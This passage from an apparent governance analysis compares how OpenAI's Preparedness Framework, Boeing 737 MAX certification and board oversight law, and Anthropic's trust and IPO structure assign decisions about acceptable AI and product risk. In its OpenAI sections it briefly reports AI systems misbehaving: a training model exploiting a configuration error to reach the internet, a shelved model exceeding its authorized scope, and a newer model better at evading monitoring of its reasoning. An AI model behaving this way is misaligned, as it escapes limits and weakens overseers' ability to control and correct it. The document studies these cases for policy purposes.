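If a model was Critical, the *Preparedness Framework* required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI then needed safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk during development as well as after release. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

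OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, explains that some training and testing of Astra continued because that work met the new security requirements, while many other tasks remained paused. On 28 August, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical, the company restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra.

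Whether this broke the rule depends on when the rule began to apply. OpenAI could argue that it had to halt only once it knew that Astra was Critical, and that by then it had introduced suitable controls. But if the rule applied as soon as OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it should have stopped all development of Astra on 7 August until it had defined the new standard. The framework gives some support to this stricter reading, since it calls for "extreme caution" and extra safeguards with models that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical. But it lists the requirement to halt under the Critical threshold, and the text does not settle the question.

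A bigger problem is the standard itself, because the framework describes in detail the protections a High model needs but gives no equivalent list for a Critical one. OpenAI's posts in August and September describe many new controls, such as cutting research computers off from the internet and monitoring the model's reasoning, but not what level of protection counts as enough. The framework let OpenAI end a halt by writing a standard itself, and OpenAI wrote this one while it had a finished model waiting for release. HSE also allowed for what reactor builders could achieve when it set its benchmark for new plants, but it did not sell reactors itself.

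OpenAI appears not to have updated its framework when it expected to. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting the framework, and it does not seem to have published a new version before the release. In its 1 September post, OpenAI still measured Astra against the April 2025 thresholds.

On a lenient reading, OpenAI complied with its binding rules but failed to do something it had only said it expected to do. A strict reader would say it also failed to halt. Nobody outside the company was responsible for deciding which reading was correct. The framework lets employees report possible violations, but OpenAI investigates the reports itself.

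### The training pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused some of its most valuable work in 2026. After the July incident, it suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that the expanded monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

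A second halt followed. On 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since built a system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still cited it as a model the company was holding back. By then OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by its own staff, and another before release. It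 had ended the 11-day halt but trained its frontier models without live internet access. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had also argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which is also Critical in cybersecurity. It is the company's first public model to reach High in AI self-improvement, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the model's safety report. OpenAI found that it behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most tests of whether it acts as intended, but in some tests it was better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning. OpenAI had relied on that monitoring as one of its protections when it released GPT-6 Astra.

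These pauses show that a company can give up time and revenue without an order from a regulator. But they are weaker evidence that it will stop when only other people are in danger. OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to contain models that escape their test environments, because an escaped model could damage its systems, expose it to lawsuits and frighten customers. In the nuclear debate, Starr expected plant owners to want safety measures that protect the plant as well as the public. The restrictions on Astra's cyber functions are better evidence, because they mainly protect outsiders and cost OpenAI some sales. Even so, OpenAI chose when each pause began, which work it covered and when it ended.

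### How the companies' thresholds compare

METR, an organization that tests frontier models, compared 12 developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. According to Anterola and colleagues' summary, nine of the 12 had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. All 12 had some way of holding people accountable, but METR found that each took its own approach to managing risk.

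Anterola and colleagues looked more closely at what the thresholds say. They concluded that companies had set them "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification", and often relied on private tests that outsiders cannot check. The differences are easy to see in cybersecurity:

| Developer and policy | What triggers the cyber threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No threshold; the previous version had postponed setting one, and version 3.0 dropped the category |
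| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model helps enough with major attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| OpenAI, High | The model automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model finds and exploits flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |

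A model with Astra's abilities therefore crossed OpenAI's highest threshold, but version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for such a model to cross. Anthropic still tested its models for these abilities but had not committed to any particular response. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the harm a model would add, while OpenAI's depends only on what the model can do. The same model could thus be rated High at OpenAI without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, for example because few attackers could get access to it.

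The proposed remedy is to express all the thresholds as expected harm per year. For each type of attack, an analyst multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success, both with and without the model. In an invented example, criminals attack a certain kind of company 1,000 times a year, 2% of attacks succeed, and each success causes $5m of damage. The expected harm is $100m a year. If a publicly available model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, the harm rises to $300m, so the model adds $200m. The analyst then adjusts the added harm for how the developer releases the model. If restricting access to trusted customers would prevent three-quarters of it, $50m would remain. Publishing the weights could push the added harm above $200m, because anyone could remove the safeguards.

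This would let outsiders compare one company's limit with another's, but the inputs are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500bn a year (plausible range $100bn to $1tn), while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6bn. Anterola and colleagues call their own values for attack numbers and success rates illustrative, and they found too little evidence to propose any limit for biological weapons. Like Koessler and colleagues, they would use the results to inform capability thresholds, not to decide whether to release a model.

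### The case for leaving the decision to developers

Developers know their models better than anyone else. OpenAI's staff could run Astra without its usual restrictions, see what it did and examine its reasoning before outsiders had access to it. A regulator without its own testers inside the company would have learned of the problem only when OpenAI chose to report it.

The companies can also act fast. OpenAI announced its concern about Astra within a day of forming it, and immediately paused some of the work. The NRC, by contrast, took more than seven years after Three Mile Island to adopt its safety goals. Because a company can rewrite its policy in weeks, it can correct thresholds that turn out to measure the wrong thing. A statute or regulation that required the best tests of 2024 might be useless by 2026.

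The two cases only partly support the claim about knowledge. OpenAI knew much about what Astra could do but misjudged its own defences. It admitted in August that before the July incident it had not monitored every training run or test in which models used tools, because it concentrated on those it considered most dangerous. A company that knows its model well may still not know how well it can contain that model. Technical knowledge also cannot determine how much risk is acceptable.

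Speed is an advantage when a company needs to stop, though a regulator with the necessary powers can also stop a company quickly, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom. Speed also has a drawback when a company is deciding to go ahead. In the 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the start of the release, the company identified a new level of danger, wrote the security requirements for it, tested its safeguards and approved them. People whose software might be attacked using Astra did not get the chance to comment that the public had on the nuclear goals.

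Of the three, the ability to revise has the most mixed effects. In August it let OpenAI tighten security within days, but in February it let Anthropic remove a commitment that might have become expensive. The nuclear regulators' procedures let the public object before a change takes effect, but neither developer's policy does. Laws in California, New York and the EU now require developers to have safety frameworks, but during these events the companies still largely set the limits themselves.

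A company could still use its knowledge and speed to test its models and stop dangerous work immediately, while someone else set the limit and approved any decision to relax it or resume the work. OpenAI has moved some way towards this view. In a post that InfoCom reported on 1 December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers adopt shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They complained that OpenAI had paused, to its competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards, and they said that society should decide how far AI may go. They did not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would have.

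## Boeing's 737 MAX: delegated certification and the directors' duty to oversee safety

Aviation already divides the work roughly this way, with a public regulator setting the safety limit and the manufacturer doing much of the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers, but federal law has long allowed the agency to delegate parts of that job to the manufacturer's staff. At Boeing, the FAA authorizes certain employees to judge on the agency's behalf whether a design complies with FAA rules. These employees know the aircraft better than most government engineers could, but Boeing pays their salaries.

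Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Much of what the public knows about how the plane was approved comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation and blamed Boeing and the FAA, which both maintained that the certification had complied with the rules.

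### How dangerous software passed certification

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could activate it.

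Boeing had a financial reason to play MCAS down. It wanted pilots of older 737s to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1m per plane if the FAA required it. That came to $200m on Southwest's firm orders and nearly $400m if the airline used all its options. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and more training. One of the Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA concurred.

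How often the FAA allows a failure to occur depends on how serious the manufacturer expects it to be. The limit is one per billion flight-hours for a catastrophic failure but one per 100,000 for a "major" one, a rating that may apply if the crew should be able to cope. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major because it assumed pilots would quickly recognize and correct it, so the stricter limit did not apply. FAA guidance assumed a reaction within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds and found the result "catastrophic".

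That result appeared in at least six internal Boeing documents, and at least four of the employees acting for the FAA knew about it. The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency, although the rules did not require Boeing to do so. In 2016 one of these employees also raised concerns about faulty sensor data and about MCAS activating repeatedly. Colleagues dismissed his concerns, and he did not pass them on to the FAA. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the employees acting for the FAA who responded said they perceived "undue pressure".

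Even Boeing's decision-makers lacked important information. In March 2016 managers approved a change that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. The chief project engineer, one of those managers, later told investigators he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. Within hours of the approval, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed to remove it did not learn of the change until after the first crash.

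Boeing hid information from the FAA, but that does not account for all of the agency's failures. FAA managers had sometimes overruled the agency's technical experts in Boeing's favour, for instance over lightning protection on Boeing's 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff in 2020, 43% of respondents believed that the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49% believed that safety concerns would not be addressed.

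### The crashes and the 2020 law

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push down the nose of Lion Air flight 610 more than 20 times, until the plane crashed into the Java Sea. The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for such an emergency but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing prepared a software fix. In December FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency could have grounded the plane in response to this estimate, but judged that the instructions would be enough for the time being.

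Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after the same kind of failure. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. Regulators outside the United States had relied heavily on the FAA's certification, but they could still ban the plane from their airspace, which gave their passengers some protection.

Congress tightened delegation in December 2020 but did not abolish it. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, the FAA approves each company employee who acts on its behalf and provides advisers for these employees to consult. The company can be fined if its managers interfere with their work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also check the assumptions about how pilots will react before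 it delegates approval of a critical system. These changes let the regulator keep using the engineers' knowledge while reducing their employer's influence over them.

Boeing's safety problems continued after the law passed. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. The fault was in manufacturing, not in the certified design. The FAA responded by capping the number of MAXs Boeing could build each month.

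### The duty of oversight before Boeing

Boeing's directors had a separate legal duty to watch over safety. The company is incorporated in Delaware, like most large US corporations, so Delaware law defines its directors' duties. Courts there rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made in good faith, even if it turned out badly. Companies may also exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty. To make directors pay after a disaster, shareholders therefore usually have to show bad faith.

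Directors' duty of oversight comes from a 1996 Delaware Court of Chancery case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250m to settle claims over illegal payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Under the test that later courts adopted, directors can be liable if they never set up a reporting system, or if they had one and consciously ignored it. A Mondaq article by lawyers on boards and AI quotes Caremark's demanding standard, that only "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight shows the necessary lack of good faith. Courts dismissed nearly all such suits for two decades.

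*Marchand v. Barnhill* showed in 2019 that shareholders could get past that stage. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular schedule for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to pass on bad news. The company argued that it had followed food safety regulations and undergone inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this did not show that the board itself had tried to monitor safety, which was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream. Courts have since applied the same principles to a drug company that violated federal rules and an auto parts company with poor financial controls, according to Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight*.

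### The suit against Boeing's directors

After the crashes, shareholders brought a derivative suit, suing on Boeing's behalf over harm they said its directors had done to the company. In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery let most of the suit proceed (*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). At that stage she had to assume that the shareholders' factual claims were true and decide whether they made liability likely enough for the case to continue, so her opinion did not find the directors liable.

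The D&O Diary (2021) explains that the ruling rested on both kinds of failure. Before the Lion Air crash, the board had no adequate system for overseeing safety. No committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board did not discuss it regularly, and managers were not required to report safety problems to the board. The information directors received about the MAX mostly concerned production and sales. After the crash, they ignored warnings, accepted management's assurances that the plane was safe, and treated the accident largely as a public relations problem. The FAA's approval of the plane did not excuse them, just as food inspections had not excused Blue Bell's board.

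JD Supra reports that the directors settled the case before trial for $237.5m. Their insurers paid the money, and it went to Boeing, less the shareholders' legal fees. The directors paid nothing themselves and admitted no wrongdoing. The payment was large for a suit of this kind but only about 1% of the roughly $20bn the crashes cost the company. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety expertise and to appoint an ombudsperson for employees' concerns.

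The victims' families received nothing from this settlement. Zurn acknowledged that passengers and their families were the main victims, but added that "corporate law recognizes another set of victims: Boeing as an enterprise, and its stockholders" (Fortune, 2021). Families had to bring their own claims against Boeing. In a separate criminal case in 2021, the company agreed to pay $2.5bn over a charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. Most of that went to airlines and $500m to the families. Prosecutors charged only one individual, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

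### What the duty leaves out

The duty of oversight governs how directors learn of and respond to dangers central to the business, but it does not set how much danger is acceptable. Suppose an AI developer's board learns that a release has a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster, discusses the estimate, records its reasons and approves the release. If the release is legal, the directors have probably met their duty. Yet in the earlier worked example, a release with that risk could leave society $2bn worse off on average.

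Delaware courts have been reluctant to apply the duty of oversight to lawful risks that a company takes for profit. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed most of a suit against Citigroup's directors over losses on risky mortgages, reasoning that the duty did not make them liable for misjudging business risk. But directors may not knowingly have the company break the law, even if they expect it to profit. How far the duty restrains a board therefore depends partly on what other laws forbid. AI developers are subject to far fewer rules than Boeing, which operated under detailed aviation regulations.

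The duty also protects the public only when harm to the public is harm to the company. At Boeing the two largely coincided. If the disaster cost the company $20bn and avoiding simulator training saved it at most $400m under the Southwest contract, avoiding the training was worth it to Boeing only if doing so raised the chance of such a disaster by less than two percentage points. This calculation leaves out Boeing's other reasons for hurrying, such as competition from Airbus, but it suggests that a board concerned only with shareholders should have asked more questions. The reasoning is weaker for an AI developer, which might cause far more harm than it could pay for.

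Normally, only the company or its shareholders can enforce the directors' duty to oversee safety. If an AI developer is privately owned by its founders, staff and a few large investors, the people able to sue may all have supported the decision to accept the risk.

### How the duty might apply to AI developers

Lawyers have so far written mostly about companies that use AI, not those that build frontier models. A Mondaq article describes a hypothetical case in which staff use an AI tool to draft a chief executive's answers to investors, nobody checks them properly, and a false statement leads to an inquiry. The article advises boards to take a company-wide view of AI, make a committee responsible for it and consider adding a director who understands it. It also warns that AI regulation is too fragmented to give directors a baseline they could safely rely on.

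The argument for applying the duty to frontier developers is stronger than that example suggests. Preventing a model from helping to kill thousands of people is at least as central to such a company as food safety was to the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Its board would need to receive dangerous test results, security failures and warnings from staff, preferably by a route that does not depend on the chief executive. If a developer's directors learned that its AI agents had broken into another company, and accepted management's word that the problem was under control, their position would be much like that of Boeing's board after the first crash. Executives might be liable too. Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's executives, but in a 2023 case about McDonald's, the same court held that corporate officers also owe a duty of oversight within their areas of responsibility.

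The best argument that the duty changes how boards behave is that it puts pressure on directors before any case reaches trial. In *Boeing*, Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) placed the ruling in a series of recent cases that exposed independent directors to possible personal liability after product safety disasters. Insurance may cover the financial loss, but it can't spare directors years of litigation or damage to their reputations. Delaware law also lets shareholders with a proper purpose demand certain company records, and minutes that never mention safety can become evidence against the board. Directors who put safety on the agenda can no longer claim that nobody told them, so they have to respond to a warning or leave a record of having ignored it.

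Lawyers quickly passed this message to their clients. Holland & Knight's *Recent Delaware Decision Highlights Heightened Board Oversight Requirements in Caremark Cases* (2021) told boards to match their committees' duties and internal reporting to the risks of their business. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) stressed that boards should document their safety oversight in a form shareholders could later inspect. Boeing had created a permanent board committee on aerospace safety in 2019, after the second crash but before the ruling.

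This shows what lawyers recommend, but not how much safer companies have become. Better reporting could well have helped at Boeing, where important facts about MCAS did not even reach the chief project engineer. It would help less at an AI developer whose directors already know the risk and want to go ahead. Those directors could hold a safety meeting every quarter, keep careful minutes and still approve every release.

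## Anthropic's trust: a public benefit corporation on the stock market

Anthropic chose to be a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires its directors to consider the public's interests as well as its shareholders'. It also has a trust whose members choose most of the directors and have no financial stake in the company. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic became the first company whose main business is frontier AI to list on a stock exchange, which brought in many new owners who want a return on their money.

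### What the directors must balance

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013. Anthropic is one, and its directors must balance other interests against its public purpose, which is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

This changes everyday decisions less than one might expect. Directors of an ordinary company can also delay a dangerous product, because courts accept almost any plausible argument that caution will benefit shareholders in the long run. But courts may rule against them if they openly put another goal first. In 2010 the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down a takeover defence that the founders of Craigslist had adopted against a minority shareholder, eBay. The founders wanted to protect the site's culture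 of public service, but the judge ruled that a for-profit company could not openly pursue a policy of not maximizing its value to shareholders.

The pressure is greatest when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, used Elon Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter as an example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). He argued that the offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have violated their duties to shareholders by turning it down, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken their doubts about Musk into account.

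The directors of a public benefit corporation could use the same freedom to reject an AI release even if they are sure shareholders would gain from it. In the earlier worked example, a release with a 0.5% chance of disaster was profitable for the developer but harmful to society on average. Directors may reject or approve such a release, because Delaware law does not say how much weight each interest deserves. They satisfy the law if their decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself make a director interested. Unless the charter provides otherwise, failing to balance the interests does not count as bad faith, so directors will rarely have to pay damages.

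The law also sets few rules for measuring the public benefit. A public benefit corporation must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has served its purpose, but the board can choose the standards and no outsider has to check the report. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. She also worried that people in Silicon Valley sincerely believe their work is good for humanity, which would make them poor judges of whether it is.

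### Who can sue

Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a listed company, a combined holding worth $2m is also enough.

Anthropic was worth about $1.3tn at the end of its first day of trading, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), so a 2% stake would have cost about $26bn. The $2m alternative is 0.00015% of the company, or roughly 20,600 shares at that day's closing price of $97.17. Because of the listing, a charity worried about AI could buy enough shares to sue, which was practically impossible before.

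Winning would still be hard, because the charity would have to show that the directors had not informed themselves, had a conflict of interest, or had made a decision that no sensible person would approve. A court applying that test would not ask whether a 0.5% risk of disaster was too high.

Members of the public cannot bring such a suit, because directors owe them no legal duty on account of their interest in the public benefit. Someone injured in an attack that Claude had helped with could still sue Anthropic for the injury, as the families of Boeing's passengers sued Boeing. But members of the public could not ask a court to block a release on the ground that the board had given their safety too little weight.

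### How Anthropic divides control

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to give people other than shareholders a say in who runs the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted the five trustees to be free of any financial interest so that they could balance the public's interests with those of stockholders. Under the 2023 design, the sitting trustees choose their successors, and the public has no vote.

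On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the document that a company must submit to US regulators before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares:

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the founders as individuals | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total |
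| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes |
| T | The trust | Elects the "Class T directors", who make up a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few special matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

Classes F and T have one share each, and neither share entitles its holder to any profits. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of them can direct it. If no majority agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

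The trust can appoint four of the board's seven directors, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). It has less control over the fourth than over the other three. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a summary of an Associated Press story, explains that the trust elects three directors by itself, the founders' votes elect three, and the trust nominates the seventh, who could break a tie between the two groups. But nobody can appoint or remove the seventh director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

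Stock exchanges normally require a nominating committee of independent directors. Nasdaq exempts Anthropic because the trust can elect most of its board, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The committee limits the trust's power over the board. Daniela Amodei is a co-founder of Anthropic and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

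This is a weaker position than Anthropic described in 2023, because three of seven directors is not a majority. Anthropic then expected the trust eventually to choose three of five, as a company spokesperson explained in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. But under the new arrangement, a director whom neither side can remove alone may be more willing to judge a dispute on its merits.

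The founders can also abolish the trust. NPR reports that this takes the approval of all seven and a majority of shareholders with voting rights, so any one founder could save the trust. If the Class F share counts in that vote with its usual 50.1%, the founders would have that majority on their own. Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, instead described an alliance of founders and employees that could neutralize the trustees' rights. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blogger's close reading of the filing, also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

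Public benefit corporation status is not permanent either. Since 2020, Delaware has let a company give it up with the approval of its board and an ordinary majority of shareholders, unless its charter sets a higher threshold.

### Whether the trust or the safety committee can stop a release

The newsletter Popular AI (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that, under the S-1, neither the trust nor its trustees have authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They cannot block a release or set a capability threshold. The most influence they had over thresholds was being consulted on changes to the earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, which let them object to a looser limit but not vote on it.

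Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, whom the trust appointed to the board in April 2026, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A Delaware board's committees have only the powers the board delegates to them, so this one can stop a release on its own only if the board has given it that power. Press accounts of the filing name the members but mention no such veto. Without a veto, the committee can examine test results and warn the other directors, which would help them meet their duty of oversight.

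### A disputed release, step by step

Suppose Anthropic's managers plan to release a new model next month. The trustees think it would give too much help to people trying to make a biological weapon and want three more months of testing, but the managers disagree.

The trustees would first have to learn of the problem, probably from the company itself. They could then put their objections to the managers, who could listen and go ahead anyway.

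Next, the trustees could turn to the board, which can order a delay and, if necessary, dismiss the chief executive, provided a majority of its seven directors agree. The three directors whom only the trust elects might vote for a delay, but they must make up their own minds rather than simply follow the trustees' wishes, and must balance shareholders' interests with the public's. Dario and Daniela Amodei, the company's two most senior executives, are also directors and would presumably support the managers. If the third director elected by the founders' votes sided with them and the trust's three voted for a delay, the seventh director would decide.

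If one of the trust's own three directors voted to release the model, the trustees could replace that director. They would need the nominating committee's consent to replace the seventh director, so they could be sure of only three votes. They also could not dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out.

Replacing directors takes time, and the managers might release the model first. If Anthropic ran the model only on computers it controlled, the board could still vote later to withdraw it, though criminals might already have obtained what they wanted from it.

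If the seventh director sided with the trustees and the board voted four to three for a delay, the managers would have to obey. But the founders could try to dissolve the trust. Its seats would then presumably be filled by a general vote, in which the founders hold 50.1%. Tallarita described almost exactly this case to NPR, a fight over whether to hold a model back for a couple of months of extra tests.

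The founders might not have to go that far. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later under pressure from investors and from staff who owned valuable equity (Time, *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*). Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, assured worried investors and customers that this could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked with Anthropic while it designed the trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could. At either company, a board that orders an unpopular delay needs enough employees to stay and accept it.

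Going to court would not help the trustees much. The trust's one share has no economic value and is far less than 2% of the company, so they could not sue over the balancing duty themselves. They would have to find another shareholder to sue, and that shareholder would face the same lenient test.

If instead the managers wanted the delay and investors opposed it, Class A holders could not outvote the founders or replace the directors, and the law would let the board put public safety ahead of profit. Under this structure, Anthropic's leaders have a great deal of freedom to be cautious, but other people have little power to make them act cautiously.

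### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned investors that it might use this freedom at their expense. Its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to a draft quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, even if shareholders lose in the near term. Given this warning, investors would find it hard to claim that Anthropic had misled them if it held back a model.

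The warning does not, however, commit Anthropic to giving up any particular amount of profit or to stopping at any particular level of danger. Companies list every risk they can think of in an S-1, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and the risk section of Anthropic's is about 94 pages long.

Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to look like a normal company. On his reading, Anthropic will not slow the growth of AI capabilities on its own. It will admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access to its systems and staff, but it wants any broader slowdown to cover the whole industry. Anthropic made the same argument when it dropped its pledge to pause, though it later delayed some training by six weeks, which shows that it has not ruled out short pauses.

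The S-1 also gives investors a reason to want faster development. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and reports the company's claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. Some researchers consider such self-improvement among the most dangerous things a developer could attempt, because people may have little time to notice a problem in one model before that model helps build the next.

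Anthropic also told investors that a catastrophic incident could cause more damage than the company could insure against, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A board that thinks only of shareholders may then accept too much risk, as in the earlier worked example.

### What the stock-market listing changes

According to the final terms in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3bn, and sold another $26bn of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Its value stayed above $2tn only briefly. By the close of trading, Anthropic was worth about $1.3tn, or $1.8tn including shares that it may still have to issue, for example to employees.

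Legal experts told NPR that the demands of being a listed company could impair judgment about safety decisions that might lower the share price, such as delaying a risky model. Investors can't vote the leaders out, but a falling price would cost the leaders and their staff money. NPR puts the employees' combined holdings at about $232bn. If news of a delay reduced the price by 5%, they would lose about $11.6bn on paper, an average of about $2m for each of the 5,300 employees. Most would lose much less because some own far more shares than others.

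Each founder owns more than 240 million shares, so the same fall would cost each of them about $1.2bn. But all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they keep that promise, charities would bear most of the loss, and each founder would lose about $230m. That may not matter much to people who would still have billions. The pledge probably makes the founders less sensitive to the share price than their employees are, which is a problem if they need those employees to support a pause.

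Employees owned equity before the listing, but its value changed mainly when Anthropic raised money. Now the share price changes every trading day, and everyone at the company can see how investors react to a delay.

Anthropic's contracts may put more pressure on it than its shareholders do. The *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by Mowshowitz, reported that the company must pay about $450bn for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, or $45bn to $64bn a year on average, and cannot cancel most of that spending. Anthropic owes $252bn of this to Google, Amazon and Microsoft however much computing power it uses, so pausing a training run would not reduce those payments. Google and Amazon hold mostly non-voting shares, but Anthropic still depends on them for computing power.

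The company could afford a pause. In June 2026, before the listing, it had about $132bn in cash and short-term investments, enough for two to three years of those cloud payments at the average rate. It could also keep selling its existing models while it held back a new one, and its third-quarter revenue was $16.8bn. Raising money from the public has made a delay of a few months easier to afford, though it has also made the cost more visible.

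### Whether protection from investors makes Anthropic safer

Anthropic argues for keeping power from investors because somebody has to be able to put its mission first. In its filing, it described the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Their voting control also makes a hostile takeover harder, which matters to a company that has long warned of AI falling into the wrong hands. An ordinary board might have to accept a very high offer, as Gadinis argued about Twitter, even if the buyer cared nothing for safety.

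The argument is strongest if investors are less cautious than the founders, which is probably true in most cases but not all. Reuters reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18bn to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who tried to raise such issues at its annual meetings. Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta's votes helped the company ignore them. Anthropic's Class A shareholders would be just as powerless if they wanted Anthropic to slow down.

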